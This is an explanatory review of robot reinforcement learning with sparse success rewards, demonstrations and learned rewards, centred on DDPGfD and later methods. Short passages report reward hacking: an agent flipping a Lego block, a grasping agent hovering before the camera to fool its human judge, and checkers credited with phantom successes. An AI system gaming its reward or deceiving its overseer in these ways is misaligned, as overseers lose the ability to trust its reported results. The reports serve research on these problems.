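# Sparse ground-truth success signals combined with demonstrations and learned dense rewards in reinforcement learning

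## Sparse success signals, dense rewards and where ground truth can enter training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In robotics, the reward usually comes from a check on the outcome. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that most robot-learning systems rely on a terminal success signal, which shows whether the robot completed the task but very little about the steps before. Researchers therefore add other guidance, chiefly demonstrations (recorded attempts by a person or another controller) and rewards computed by a trained model. A system known for learning from demonstrations or a learned reward may still depend on the outcome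 check.

### The plug and the reward of 10

Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, gave a robot arm several insertion tasks. The simplest is pushing a plug into a socket on a table. A person guiding the arm by hand needs about 25 steps, or five seconds, for one attempt (an episode). At each step, the agent receives a state (the arm's joint positions, velocities and torques, and the positions of the plug and socket) and chooses an action (a velocity for each joint). The reward is 0 until the plug comes within a small tolerance of its goal at the bottom of the socket. Then the agent receives 10 and the episode ends.

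The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, in this case a neural network. Its aim is a high return, the sum of rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.99 for a robot that plugs in a phone charger. Measured from the start of the episode, a success on the 25th step gives a return of 10 × 0.99²⁴, or about 7.9, and a success on the tenth step gives about 9.1. Discounting therefore favours quick insertions. A failed attempt returns 0, however close the plug came.

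Most of the methods at issue train a second network beside the policy. This critic estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), and training moves each estimate towards a target built from the next step:

target = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) the action the policy would take there. For the step on which the plug goes home, the target is simply 10, since nothing follows. Once the critic has learned that, the target for the step before becomes 9.9, for the one before that 9.8, and so the value of success spreads backwards through the episode. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. An off-policy learner can do all this with transitions that some other controller produced, drawing them from a store of past experience called the replay buffer.

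With a sparse success reward, every stored reward is 0 until the data include a success, so the critic has no basis for rating one action above another before then.

### Why chance rarely finds the socket

An untrained policy moves more or less at random. Suppose, for illustration, that at each of the 25 steps a random movement has an even chance of keeping the plug on a course that still leads into the socket. An attempt then succeeds once in 2²⁵ tries, or about 34 million. At five seconds an attempt, the arm would need, on average, more than five years of continuous operation to get its first reward.

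In *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated arm was rewarded only for picking up an object and putting it on a particular shelf. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on this task for a billion frames without receiving a reward. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the episode ends at the goal and there is no discounting, then the expected return from a starting position equals the probability of reaching the goal from there. The sparse reward is therefore an exact measure of the task, but it is useless to an untrained agent, whose probability of success is close to zero from nearly every starting position. To address this, Florensa, Held and colleagues started training right beside the goal and gradually moved the starting points further away.

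The severity of the problem depends on where the arm starts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) trained a real arm to insert a USB plug from a reset position 5 cm above the goal, with a reward of 1 when the connection went live. Two standard algorithms with no other help reached 16% and 44% success. With demonstrations added, success reached 100% on the same sparse reward.

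### Distance rewards and the outside of the socket

The obvious fix is a dense reward, which gives informative feedback at most or all steps. For the plug, a programmer might set the reward to the negative of the distance between plug and goal. When Vecerik and colleagues tried this, their learning algorithm quickly reached a spot on the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening. The goal lies at the bottom of the socket, which the plug can enter only through the opening. A plug pressed against the outer wall may be very close to the goal in a straight line, but to get inside it must back off and go around the rim, and the first steps of that detour lower the reward. Florensa and colleagues describe the same problem for an arm that should slide a ring onto a peg, where rewarding closeness to the bottom of the peg produces a policy that lays the ring down next to it. *Keeping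 Your Distance* (Trott, 2019) treats such local optima as the usual reason simple distance rewards fail.

A better dense reward can avoid this problem. Vecerik and colleagues designed one that first rewards alignment with the opening and then depth, with an offset so that the reward rises throughout an insertion. With it, every algorithm they compared could solve the simulated tasks. But it needed tuning, because each dimension of the position error had its own weight and the two phases had to be balanced. A more detailed reward can still fail. In *What, not how* (2020), the reward for a hard insertion task averaged a term for the insertion itself with terms for several of the skills it requires, but deliberately included none for the angle at which the peg must enter. In both simulation and on the real robot, the agent learned to reach the object and push it close to the hole but got no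 further.

In all these cases the full insertion would still have earned the most reward, but the search failed to reach it. A dense reward can also assign the most reward to the wrong behaviour. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the block over instead. Earning a high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a pitfall separate from sparsity. Schoettler and colleagues saw a version of it on a real robot arm. When they rewarded the arm for making its camera image resemble a picture of the finished insertion, the policy sometimes moved the plug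 down in front of the socket or behind it.

### Rewards that a model computes

Researchers can train a model to produce the dense reward instead of writing it by hand. The training data come from four main sources.

- **Demonstrations:** a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell demonstrated behaviour from the agent's own, and the agent earns more the more its behaviour passes for demonstrated.
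- **Human preferences:** a person picks the better of two recorded attempts, and training adjusts a model until it gives the preferred one the higher score.
- **Success labels:** a classifier learns from sorted images to output the probability that a new image shows the finished task.
- **Video:** the time order of a successful recording supplies the target, so that a frame 60% of the way through counts as a progress score of 0.6.

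All of these numbers are estimates. Zhang and colleagues point out that the video method assumes later moments are closer to completion. A fumbled grasp in the middle of a recording contradicts this assumption. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* that an inaccurate progress estimate can steer a policy towards states that look like success but are not. A plug resting on the rim of its socket would be one example.

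### What counts as ground truth

A ground-truth success signal checks whether the robot completed the task without relying on the learned parts of the system. Vecerik and colleagues used pose measurements on the physical robot. They supplied the socket's position, calculated the position of the part in the gripper from the arm's joint angles, and counted the attempt as a success if the distance between the two was below the tolerance. Schoettler and colleagues checked for an electrical connection, which they call the "exact true reward" for connecting a cable. They had three types of connector but could detect the connection automatically only for USB.

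A simulator already has the position of every object, so a few lines of code can check for success. The simulated tasks in *eRLT* (2026) use each benchmark's own success test, with a reward of −1 on every step without success and 0 on the step that succeeds. These values differ from the 0 and 10 used for the plug, but the reward still changes only on completion, so it provides no more guidance on how to succeed.

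When neither sensors nor a simulator can determine success, a person does. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained real robots to insert chargers and Ethernet plugs, and the only reward was a supervisor's label at the end of each episode, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Zhao and colleagues gave their operator a button for the phone charger task, and used the button even for a task that ran in simulation. For a third task, laying a cloth on a frame, they used a camera and an image-segmentation model to measure how far the cloth overlapped its target, and counted an overlap score above 0.85 as success. This last check is a borderline case of ground truth, because people chose the threshold but the measurement comes from a trained network and includes its errors.

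*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 such judges of robot behaviour and found that the easier, earlier and more frequent a verdict is, the less one can learn about the task from a high score. Human verdicts are closest to what the task was meant to achieve, but take the most effort to obtain. Coded rules are easy to apply repeatedly once someone has made the relevant state measurable, but the survey lists true-or-false tests on the final state as available only in simulation. Judging a real robot mostly takes a person's time. Zhao and colleagues allowed each method 90 episodes per real task, which required few button presses, but someone had to watch the robot to make them.

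Hand-coded checks can also be wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success checkers of 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with the checker's code and proposed situations in which the two might disagree. The team's software then simulated those situations, ran the unmodified checker and had a second model judge the rendered images. They confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty were phantom successes, in which the checker passed an unfinished task. For example, the checker for placing an object on a stand tested only whether the gripper had been commanded to open, so it returned success while the gripper still held a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. The other 21 were silent failures, in which the checker rejected a completed task, such as a stapler correctly placed on its mat but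 turned by 5°.

The term "ground truth" describes where a verdict comes from and doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct. When Song and colleagues rescored released policies with repaired checkers, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed, though no ranking did. Errors were larger on some tasks. On a bell-pressing task, one policy lost every success the original checker had credited to it, because its gripper had stopped above the bell each time. Such errors could do more harm during training, since a false success earns the same reward as a real one and reinforcement would make it more frequent. Human judges can also be fooled. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* includes a grasping agent that learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the person watching to be holding the object.

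### Five places where it can enter

If a laboratory trains the plug-inserting arm with a learned reward, ground truth may still have shaped the policy, either through the reward formula or through other parts of training.

Ground truth can enter training through the agent's reward. The 10 given for a true insertion can be the whole reward, or it can be added to a learned dense reward.

A replay buffer stores a demonstration as a series of transitions, each containing a state, an action, the next state and a reward. In DDPG from Demonstrations, a method by Vecerik and colleagues, each recording contains exactly one transition with a non-zero reward. They collected 100 recordings per experiment, so the critic had 100 examples of success to learn from before the arm took its first action.

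**The termination condition.** When an episode ends, the critic's target no longer includes future value. Ending episodes at a true success therefore changes what the critic learns, even without a reward for success.

A success classifier used as a reward model needs training images that a person or a sensor has already labeled. Successful demonstrations also depend on labels, though less obviously, because someone has to choose recordings that show success. Liu and colleagues report learning on a real robot arm without any ground-truth reward. An off-the-shelf vision-language model judges each promising episode by comparing one frame with a picture of the completed task. A video generator adapted to a few expert recordings produces that picture, so human knowledge of what success looks like enters training through the recordings. In their test on closing a tap, the model's judgments were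 correct 100% of the time with reference pictures and 42% without them.

Ground truth can enter training through **the choice of settings or checkpoints**. Someone must pick each method's settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a learned reward against other terms, and can choose among checkpoints, the policies saved during training. If a laboratory runs twenty configurations and keeps the one with the most true insertions, it has used the ground-truth check to select the policy, even if the check was never part of the reward. Papers often describe this selection only briefly. Vecerik and colleagues, for example, state only that they tuned their settings in advance and kept them fixed.

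Measuring a finished policy with the ground-truth check does not make the check part of training. Nearly all robotics papers measure policies this way, so a success rate in a results table is no evidence that training depended on ground truth. The check counts as part of training only if the final policy would have been different without it. The rescoring by Song and colleagues does not meet this criterion, because the repaired checkers only observed policies that other groups had already released. A laboratory that scores ten checkpoints with the true check and reports the best one does meet it, even if it calls the scores evaluation.

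## Demonstrations in the replay buffer: DDPG from Demonstrations

Vecerik and colleagues trained the plug-inserting arm with DDPG from Demonstrations (DDPGfD). They put recordings of human insertions into the replay buffer of an existing off-policy algorithm and kept the sparse reward of 10 for a completed insertion. Most of their other changes help that reward spread from the last step of an attempt to the steps before it. The method can learn from the demonstrations only because each recording contains a ground-truth reward.

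### The actor and the critic

The underlying algorithm is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. It suits continuous actions, such as joint velocities. An earlier algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), compares the critic's values for all possible actions and takes the action with the highest value. That is impractical for a seven-joint arm, since even three settings per joint give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. DDPG instead trains a policy network, the actor, to output a single action for each state.

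The critic trains on small random batches of transitions from the buffer. For each one, training reduces the squared gap between the critic's estimate and its target:

L₁ = (r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′)) − Q(s, a))²

Q′ and π′ are older copies of the critic and the actor, known as target networks. Without them, every update to the critic would also change its own targets, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that training could then diverge. The difference inside the brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, δ.

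The actor learns from the critic alone. For each sampled state, training computes how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor's weights θ to move its output uphill:

∇J ≈ average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇_θ π(s), taken at a = π(s)

Where the critic's slope ∇ₐQ is zero, the actor gets no update. During training, the agent adds random noise to the actor's output so that it also tries nearby actions.

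### Loading and keeping the recordings

Neither update requires the agent to have chosen the action a, so human recordings can go straight into the buffer. A person made these recordings by guiding a real arm by the wrist while a simulated arm copied its joint positions. For the physical task, a second real arm copied the first, so the person's hand did not affect the forces on the arm that held the part.

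DDPGfD loads the demonstrations into the replay buffer before training begins and never deletes a transition. The original DDPG discards its oldest data when the buffer is full, so it would eventually lose the demonstrations.

Work on a much simpler problem suggests that early loading matters too. In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) ran DDPG 10,000 times on a one-dimensional task in which any small step to the left of the start earns the reward. About 1% of the runs failed even though random actions kept finding the reward. All runs that found it within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it by step 1,600. Without a reward, the actor quickly drifted to an extreme action. In the failed runs, the critic then became flat around that action, so the actor had no gradient to follow. These runs still failed after a switch to perfect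 behaviour at 20,000 steps. The paper did not test demonstrations, but its result implies that they could help less if added late.

DDPGfD also reuses its data heavily, performing 40 learning updates for every step the robot takes, so a 25-step attempt leads to 1,000 updates. This saves robot time, but as the policy improves, old data cover fewer of the states it visits, and the critic's estimates for the new states can be badly wrong. Vecerik and colleagues found that updates stayed equally effective up to 20 per step, and chose 40 as a compromise between data efficiency and stability. They also added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights of both networks, to make the final performance more stable.

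### How a reward of 10 travels back through 25 steps

In this example, one recorded demonstration has 25 steps, with a reward of 0 on the first 24 and 10 on the last. Vecerik and colleagues do not state their discount factor, so the example uses γ = 0.99. It also assumes that the critic starts at 0 everywhere and fits its targets exactly before each refresh of the target networks, and that the actor already outputs the demonstrator's actions.

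With 1-step backups, only step 25 has a non-zero target at first. Each refresh moves the value back one step, so it takes 24 refreshes to reach the first step, where it is about 7.9. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this step-by-step movement as the limitation of 1-step backups in long tasks with sparse rewards.

An n-step backup adds up n recorded rewards before it relies on the critic:

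Rₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ′(sₙ, π′(sₙ))

With n = 10, the reward on step 25 falls within the sum for every step from 16 onwards. Step 16 gets 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.1 immediately. After one refresh, step 6 gets 0.99¹⁰ times the value of step 16, or about 8.3. A second refresh brings the value back to step 1, where it is again about 7.9.

| Refreshes of the target networks | Steps with a value, 1-step backups | Steps with a value, 10-step backups |
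|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 16–25 |
| 1 | 24–25 | 6–25 |
| 2 | 23–25 | 1–25 |
| 24 | 1–25 | 1–25 |

DDPGfD stores experience in both forms and trains the critic on both:

L_critic = L₁ + λ₁Lₙ + λ₂L_reg

Here Lₙ is the n-step loss, L_reg is the L2 penalty, and the λ terms set their weights. Early in training, the 1-step and n-step backups give different targets for the same step, so the estimate settles between them until the 1-step targets approach the n-step targets.

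N-step backups have another benefit when the assumption about the actor does not hold. An untrained actor does not output the demonstrator's actions, so the 1-step target for step 24 uses the critic's value for whatever the actor would do next, perhaps pushing the plug against the rim. The demonstrator's reward of 10 may then not pass back at all. Matheron and colleagues identify this as one reason DDPG can fail to learn from rewards already in its buffer. A 10-step backup takes the rewards for the last ten steps directly from the recording, whatever the actor would have done.

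The 10-step return for an action also introduces bias, because it includes what the demonstrator achieved over the following nine steps. The target is too high if the current policy would perform those steps badly, and too low if the policy has become faster than the demonstrator. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that n-step Q-learning doesn't correct for this mismatch, and that for n above 1 it is unclear which policy the learned values describe. In practice the error is often tolerable. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that uncorrected n-step returns improved agents even when all their data came from another agent. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) avoid the mismatch in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, where the critic evaluates a whole sequence of actions, so the recorded rewards result from exactly the actions being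 evaluated.

### Choosing which transitions to replay

A buffer that holds 100 demonstrations of 25 steps each contains one rewarded transition in every 25. If the agent then fails 1,000 attempts of the same length, the share falls to one in 275, and uniform sampling will rarely draw a rewarded transition.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Prioritized Experience Replay* by sampling transitions with a large TD error more often. Their example was a chain of n states where one wrong action ends the episode and the only reward is at the far end. As with the plug, random actions almost never reach the reward, so the few successes are stored among many near-identical failures. Replaying the transitions in the best possible order took exponentially fewer updates than sampling them uniformly. A real learner doesn't know that order, so the method uses the TD error as a practical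 substitute. On Atari video games, DQN with prioritised replay beat the uniform version on 41 of 49 games.

DDPGfD gives transition i the priority

pᵢ = δᵢ² + λ₃|∇ₐQ(sᵢ, aᵢ)|² + ε + ε_D

The first term is the squared TD error. The second is large where the critic's slope would change the actor most. The small constant ε keeps every transition in play, and ε_D is a bonus that only demonstration transitions receive. The probability of drawing transition i is then

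P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

with α = 0.3. This exponent softens the differences, so a transition with 100 times the priority of another comes up only about four times as often.

Uneven sampling would by itself distort the averages that the critic learns. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each update by an importance weight:

wᵢ = (1/N · 1/P(i))^β

N is the number of transitions in the buffer. With β = 1, the correction is complete, and a transition drawn four times as often counts a quarter as much each time. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1 by the end of training. Vecerik and colleagues set it to 1 throughout so that the critic would learn about the correct distribution from the start. The demonstration bonus therefore replaces occasional large updates with frequent small ones, which Schaul and colleagues consider safer for neural networks, without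 giving the demonstrations more total weight on average.

DDPGfD's prioritised replay has held up poorly in later tests. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested prioritised replay on a 50-state chain with one final reward, the kind of task it should suit best. It sped up learning when the policy was fixed and the values were stored in a table. When the agent also had to improve its policy, no prioritised version consistently beat uniform sampling. Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) adapted DDPGfD to industrial connectors in *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They found that prioritisation "consistently hurt performance" and went back to uniform sampling. They suspect the cause is the growing gap between the old data and the current policy.

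### The success test

All of this machinery distributes a reward that comes from a few lines of hand-written code. The test adds up weighted distances between points on the plug and points in the socket:

r = 10 if Σᵢ W_g‖gᵢ − xᵢ‖ < ε, otherwise r = 0

Here xᵢ is the position of a tip of the plug, gᵢ is the goal site for that tip, W_g weights the components of the error, and ε is a tolerance (unrelated to the constant in the priority formula). A clip with two prongs has two tips, and the sum includes both distances. Passing the test also ends the episode.

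On the real robot, the success test used prong positions calculated from the arm's joint angles. In a follow-up, *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) point out that joint sensors cannot detect a plug bending. Because the part was a flexible nylon clip, the calculation could place a prong in its hole when the prong had folded against the housing. The follow-up used a trained image classifier to judge success instead.

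### Experiments on insertion

The four simulated tasks were to push a peg into a hole, slide a hard drive into a computer chassis, press a two-pronged clip into its housing, and insert a plug attached to a cable, with the cable modelled as a chain of 20 links. Recording the 100 demonstrations for each task took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. The experiments compared DDPG and DDPGfD under both the sparse reward and the hand-tuned shaped reward, with results reported over 64 trials. Plain DDPG also had prioritised replay, n-step returns and L2 regularisation, so its results show how well those features worked without demonstrations. The experiments also included supervised imitation, in which a network learned to predict the demonstrator's actions without using a reward.

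DDPGfD outperformed DDPG on every task, even when DDPG had the shaped reward, and it learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from the shaped one. Its results also varied less between trials. It usually learned to insert the part in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. The discount favours quick insertions, and no term in DDPGfD's losses makes the policy imitate the slower demonstrations. Supervised imitation performed poorly on all four tasks. The published curves plot the shaped reward whichever reward the agent trained on, so they allow a fair comparison of learning speed but do not show success rates.

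In a second experiment, Vecerik and colleagues trained DDPGfD on the simulated clip with the sparse reward and 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 100 demonstrations. One demonstration was enough to solve the task, which surprised them because it contains only one rewarded transition. It was probably enough because the backups turn that one reward into values for every state along the path. The gains from adding demonstrations diminished between 50 and 100.

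Two later systems also learn from a single demonstration, and both keep the sparse task reward. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) uses demonstrations to supply early value estimates and tested 1, 5, 10 and 50 demonstrations. One was enough, and more made learning faster. *FlashRFCL* (2026) uses one demonstration per task and can start simulated attempts from states along it. The method worked with two off-policy algorithms but failed completely with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that could use the demonstration only for starting states.

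There is less evidence from the physical robot. Vecerik and colleagues report two runs on the clip task, in which DDPGfD with the sparse reward learned faster than DDPG with the shaped one. Luo and colleagues later ran a much larger test, in which their version of DDPGfD succeeded in 13,069 of 13,096 insertion trials (99.8%) across three types of connector. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations solved none of these tasks.

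### What the demonstrations replaced

In DDPGfD, demonstrations replaced the shaping reward. Both help an untrained arm find the socket, and with demonstrations in the replay buffer, the shaping reward's carefully balanced distance terms added little. An engineer can therefore spend 10 to 15 minutes guiding the arm instead of a long time tuning the reward.

DDPGfD still needs the task reward, because the demonstrations help only by leading to a transition with a reward of 10. If every reward were 0, in the demonstrations and during practice, a critic that outputs 0 everywhere would make both the 1-step and n-step losses zero. Its gradient with respect to the action would also be zero, so the actor would have no learning signal. No other term in DDPGfD pulls the policy towards the demonstrator, so even 100 flawless demonstrations would not teach it to insert a plug.

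The success test also sets the rewards for the agent's own attempts. From these rewards, the agent can learn which variations still end in an insertion, and so improve on the demonstrator. Luo and colleagues kept this arrangement for their connectors and computed the reward from the ground-truth pose of the arm. When the plug slipped down the outside of the socket, the sparse reward gave the agent no information about how to recover, so a person took over the controls and lifted the plug back. About ten such corrections were enough for the agent to succeed.

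Imitation without any reward worked better in the follow-up by Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues than in the 2017 experiments. A policy trained only by imitation, with visual features, inserted the clip about 80% of the time when the socket stayed still and about 40% when it moved between attempts. It took about 7.6 seconds per insertion, compared with 7.3 for the demonstrator and 3.2 for the reinforcement learner, which was rewarded by the image classifier.

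### DQfD, the predecessor for discrete actions

DDPGfD adapts *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD; Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), which many of the same researchers had developed for Atari games, where the player chooses among at most 18 actions. A person played each of 42 games between three and twelve times, and the recordings included the game's reward for each move. DQfD likewise keeps the demonstrations permanently, gives them a priority bonus (1.0, against 0.001 for the agent's own transitions) and mixes 1-step returns with n-step returns, using n = 10.

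Unlike DDPGfD, it also trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before the agent starts to play, and it includes a term for imitation:

J_E = maxₐ[Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. The loss reaches zero only when the demonstrator's action scores at least 0.8 above every alternative. Without this term, pre-training goes wrong because the recordings contain no data on actions the demonstrator never took. The critic's values for those actions are arbitrary, and Q-learning computes its targets from the highest value, even when that value belongs to one of these actions.

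DQfD outscored the same kind of learner trained without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games over the first million steps. That learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, whereas pure imitation scored lower than the demonstrator in every game.

Hester and colleagues also tested two methods that put demonstrations in the buffer but have no imitation term. Both did worse than DQfD on the two games compared, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q-Bert*. DDPGfD has no imitation term either and still solved its insertion tasks, perhaps because an insertion takes only about 25 decisions, while a recorded game could last 20 minutes. Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues nevertheless added an imitation term to DDPGfD in their follow-up, along with pre-training, failed demonstrations and other changes to the critic. The new version needed roughly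 one-sixtieth of the training time. In simulation, pre-training without the additional losses made the agent worse, and the harm grew with more pre-training.

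## Later ways of replaying demonstrations with a sparse reward

In DDPGfD, a demonstration influences the policy only through the critic. Later methods also let it influence the policy more directly, and they change how often the learner replays it. All of these methods except SQIL keep a sparse reward based on a check of the outcome. SQIL instead rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator.

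### An imitation loss that the critic can switch off

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated arm to build a tower from blocks scattered on a table. They also started from DDPG, but kept the demonstrations in a second replay buffer. Each training batch combined 1,024 of the agent's own transitions with 128 from demonstrations, so demonstrations made up one-ninth of every batch, however much experience the agent collected.

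The actor also gets a second training signal, a behaviour-cloning loss that measures how far its output is from the demonstrator's action:

L_BC = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

The last factor, called the Q-filter, is 1 if the critic assigns a higher value to the demonstrator's action than to the actor's, and 0 otherwise. The actor's weights then move along λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L_BC, where ∇J is the usual DDPG gradient. The filter stops imitation in each state where the critic assigns a higher value to the actor's action. Without it, the imitation loss would permanently hold the actor to the demonstrator's behaviour. DQfD's margin loss has this drawback because it favours the demonstrator's action even after the agent has found a better one.

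The filter depends on the task reward. If every reward were 0 and the critic output 0 everywhere, the two ratings would be equal and the imitation loss would be zero. The reward is based on distance. For moving a single object, it is 0 when the object is within 5 cm of its goal and −1 otherwise. For stacking, the fully sparse reward is 1 only when all the blocks are in place, while a "step" reward increases by 1 for each block that reaches its target.

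Nair and colleagues also used hindsight experience replay (HER), which stores each episode twice, once with its original goal and once as a success, with the final position as the goal. This let the agent learn to slide a puck to a target from 100 demonstrations, only seven of which had succeeded. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (Lanier, McAleer and Baldi, 2019) points out that the learner needs access to the reward function to recompute the reward for the substituted goal. A distance formula can do this for any goal, but a supervisor's verdict covers only the goal of the episode just watched.

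In some experiments, training episodes also began from a random state in a demonstration. These resets let the agent practice from states closer to success, but they require a simulator or some other way to restore an arbitrary state.

### Building a tower from 100 demonstrations

Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of building a six-block tower in virtual reality, and used parts of them for shorter towers. They discarded more than half of their attempts because they had knocked the tower over when releasing a block, so people had already filtered the demonstrations for success. The table gives success rates.

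| Blocks and reward | Full method | Full method with resets | Imitation only | HER without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – |

Each figure is the median of the runs' best success rates. Each method had five runs with three blocks but only one with six, so the results for the tallest tower are uncertain.

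Training the actor by imitation and then continuing with reinforcement learning did no better than imitation alone. The critic was still untrained when reinforcement learning began, and its gradients destroyed the actor's learned weights almost immediately.

Nair and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the behaviour-cloning loss, learning took about twice as long for three blocks and never succeeded on taller towers. With four blocks and the step reward, the agent trained without this loss added one block and then stopped, although its buffer contained demonstrations of taller towers. Adding another block risks knocking down those already in place, which would lower the reward. The behaviour-cloning loss led the policy to keep stacking despite this risk. Without hindsight relabelling, three-block success stayed at 0%. Removing the Q-filter slowed learning on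 three blocks but had mixed effects on taller towers, perhaps because the step reward already gave the agent more guidance.

Lanier and colleagues later trained an agent to stack more than two blocks from a sparse reward without demonstrations. They gave the agent an extra reward for reaching states that a learned model predicted poorly, trained it on easier tasks first, and relabelled the goal for each block separately. The sparse reward still relied on the distance test.

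### How often to replay a demonstration

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, made the share of demonstrations in each batch an adjustable setting, ρ. Their agent, R2D3, trained on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, seen in first person, with details that changed every episode. In one task, it must find a stick, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and collect a large apple in the next room. Collecting the apple gives the agent the ground-truth reward and ends the episode.

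R2D3 fills each place in a batch from the demonstration buffer with probability ρ and from the agent's own buffer otherwise. It trains a critic with memory, using 5-step returns. In a comparison of four values of ρ across 120 agents, small values worked better. The value 1/256 was best on four tasks, and the choice made little difference on two others. With 32 sequences per batch, a ρ of 1/256 gives one demonstration sequence in every eight batches on average.

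With 100 demonstrations per task, R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and performed at least as well as the average demonstrator on four. Without demonstrations, the same agent received no positive reward on any task in at least 10 billion steps. Imitation alone and a version of DQfD also failed to learn any task. Before R2D3 earned its first rewards in the ball task, it often picked up and raised the stick, while the agent without demonstrations rarely touched it. Replaying the successful demonstrations had apparently given those early actions some value.

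One of the two failures, on a throwing task, was partly due to poor demonstrations, only 54% of which had succeeded. After the team added 30 more, every run solved the task.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, use a much larger share. Their method, RLPD, takes half of every batch from prior data and half from the agent's own experience. It has no imitation loss and no pre-training. To spread rewards quickly, it performs 20 updates per step and trains ten critics. Each target uses the lowest estimate from a random subset Z of one or two of them:

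target = r + γ min_{i∈Z} Qᵢ′(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy

Here a′ may be an action that appears nowhere in the data. If the critics overrate it, the error enters the target and can grow with each update. RLPD limits this error with layer normalisation, which rescales the features ψ inside the critic to a bounded length before the final weights w combine them:

|Q(s, a)| = |wᵀ relu(ψ(s, a))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ(s, a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖

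The critic's output therefore cannot exceed the size of w, however unfamiliar the action is. The agent can still try that action and learn its real value.

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on a simulated hand that spins a pen, opens a door or moves a ball, with a binary reward from the simulator's success check. When they kept only the 22 human demonstrations from a dataset of 500 recordings, RLPD still outperformed earlier methods. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the three tasks. The share of prior data mattered less, and 50% was the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance.

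The two results differ greatly, but they come from different algorithms and tasks. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that frequent replay makes the agent overfit to its demonstrations, which would be especially harmful when every episode looks different.

### Demonstrations from a planner

The best share can also change during training. In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to push boxes, set tyres upright and roll them. A person would struggle to demonstrate such movements on a robot of this shape, so they generated demonstrations with a planner in simulation. The planner tries many random action sequences, scores them with a hand-tuned dense cost function, and carries out the start of the best one.

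The learner never receives that dense cost. Its reward is 0 at the goal, −1 on every other normal step and −2/(1 − γ) for a crash. With γ = 0.99, the reward for a crash is −200, while the discounted return for never reaching the goal is at worst −100, so the robot cannot gain by falling over to end the episode.

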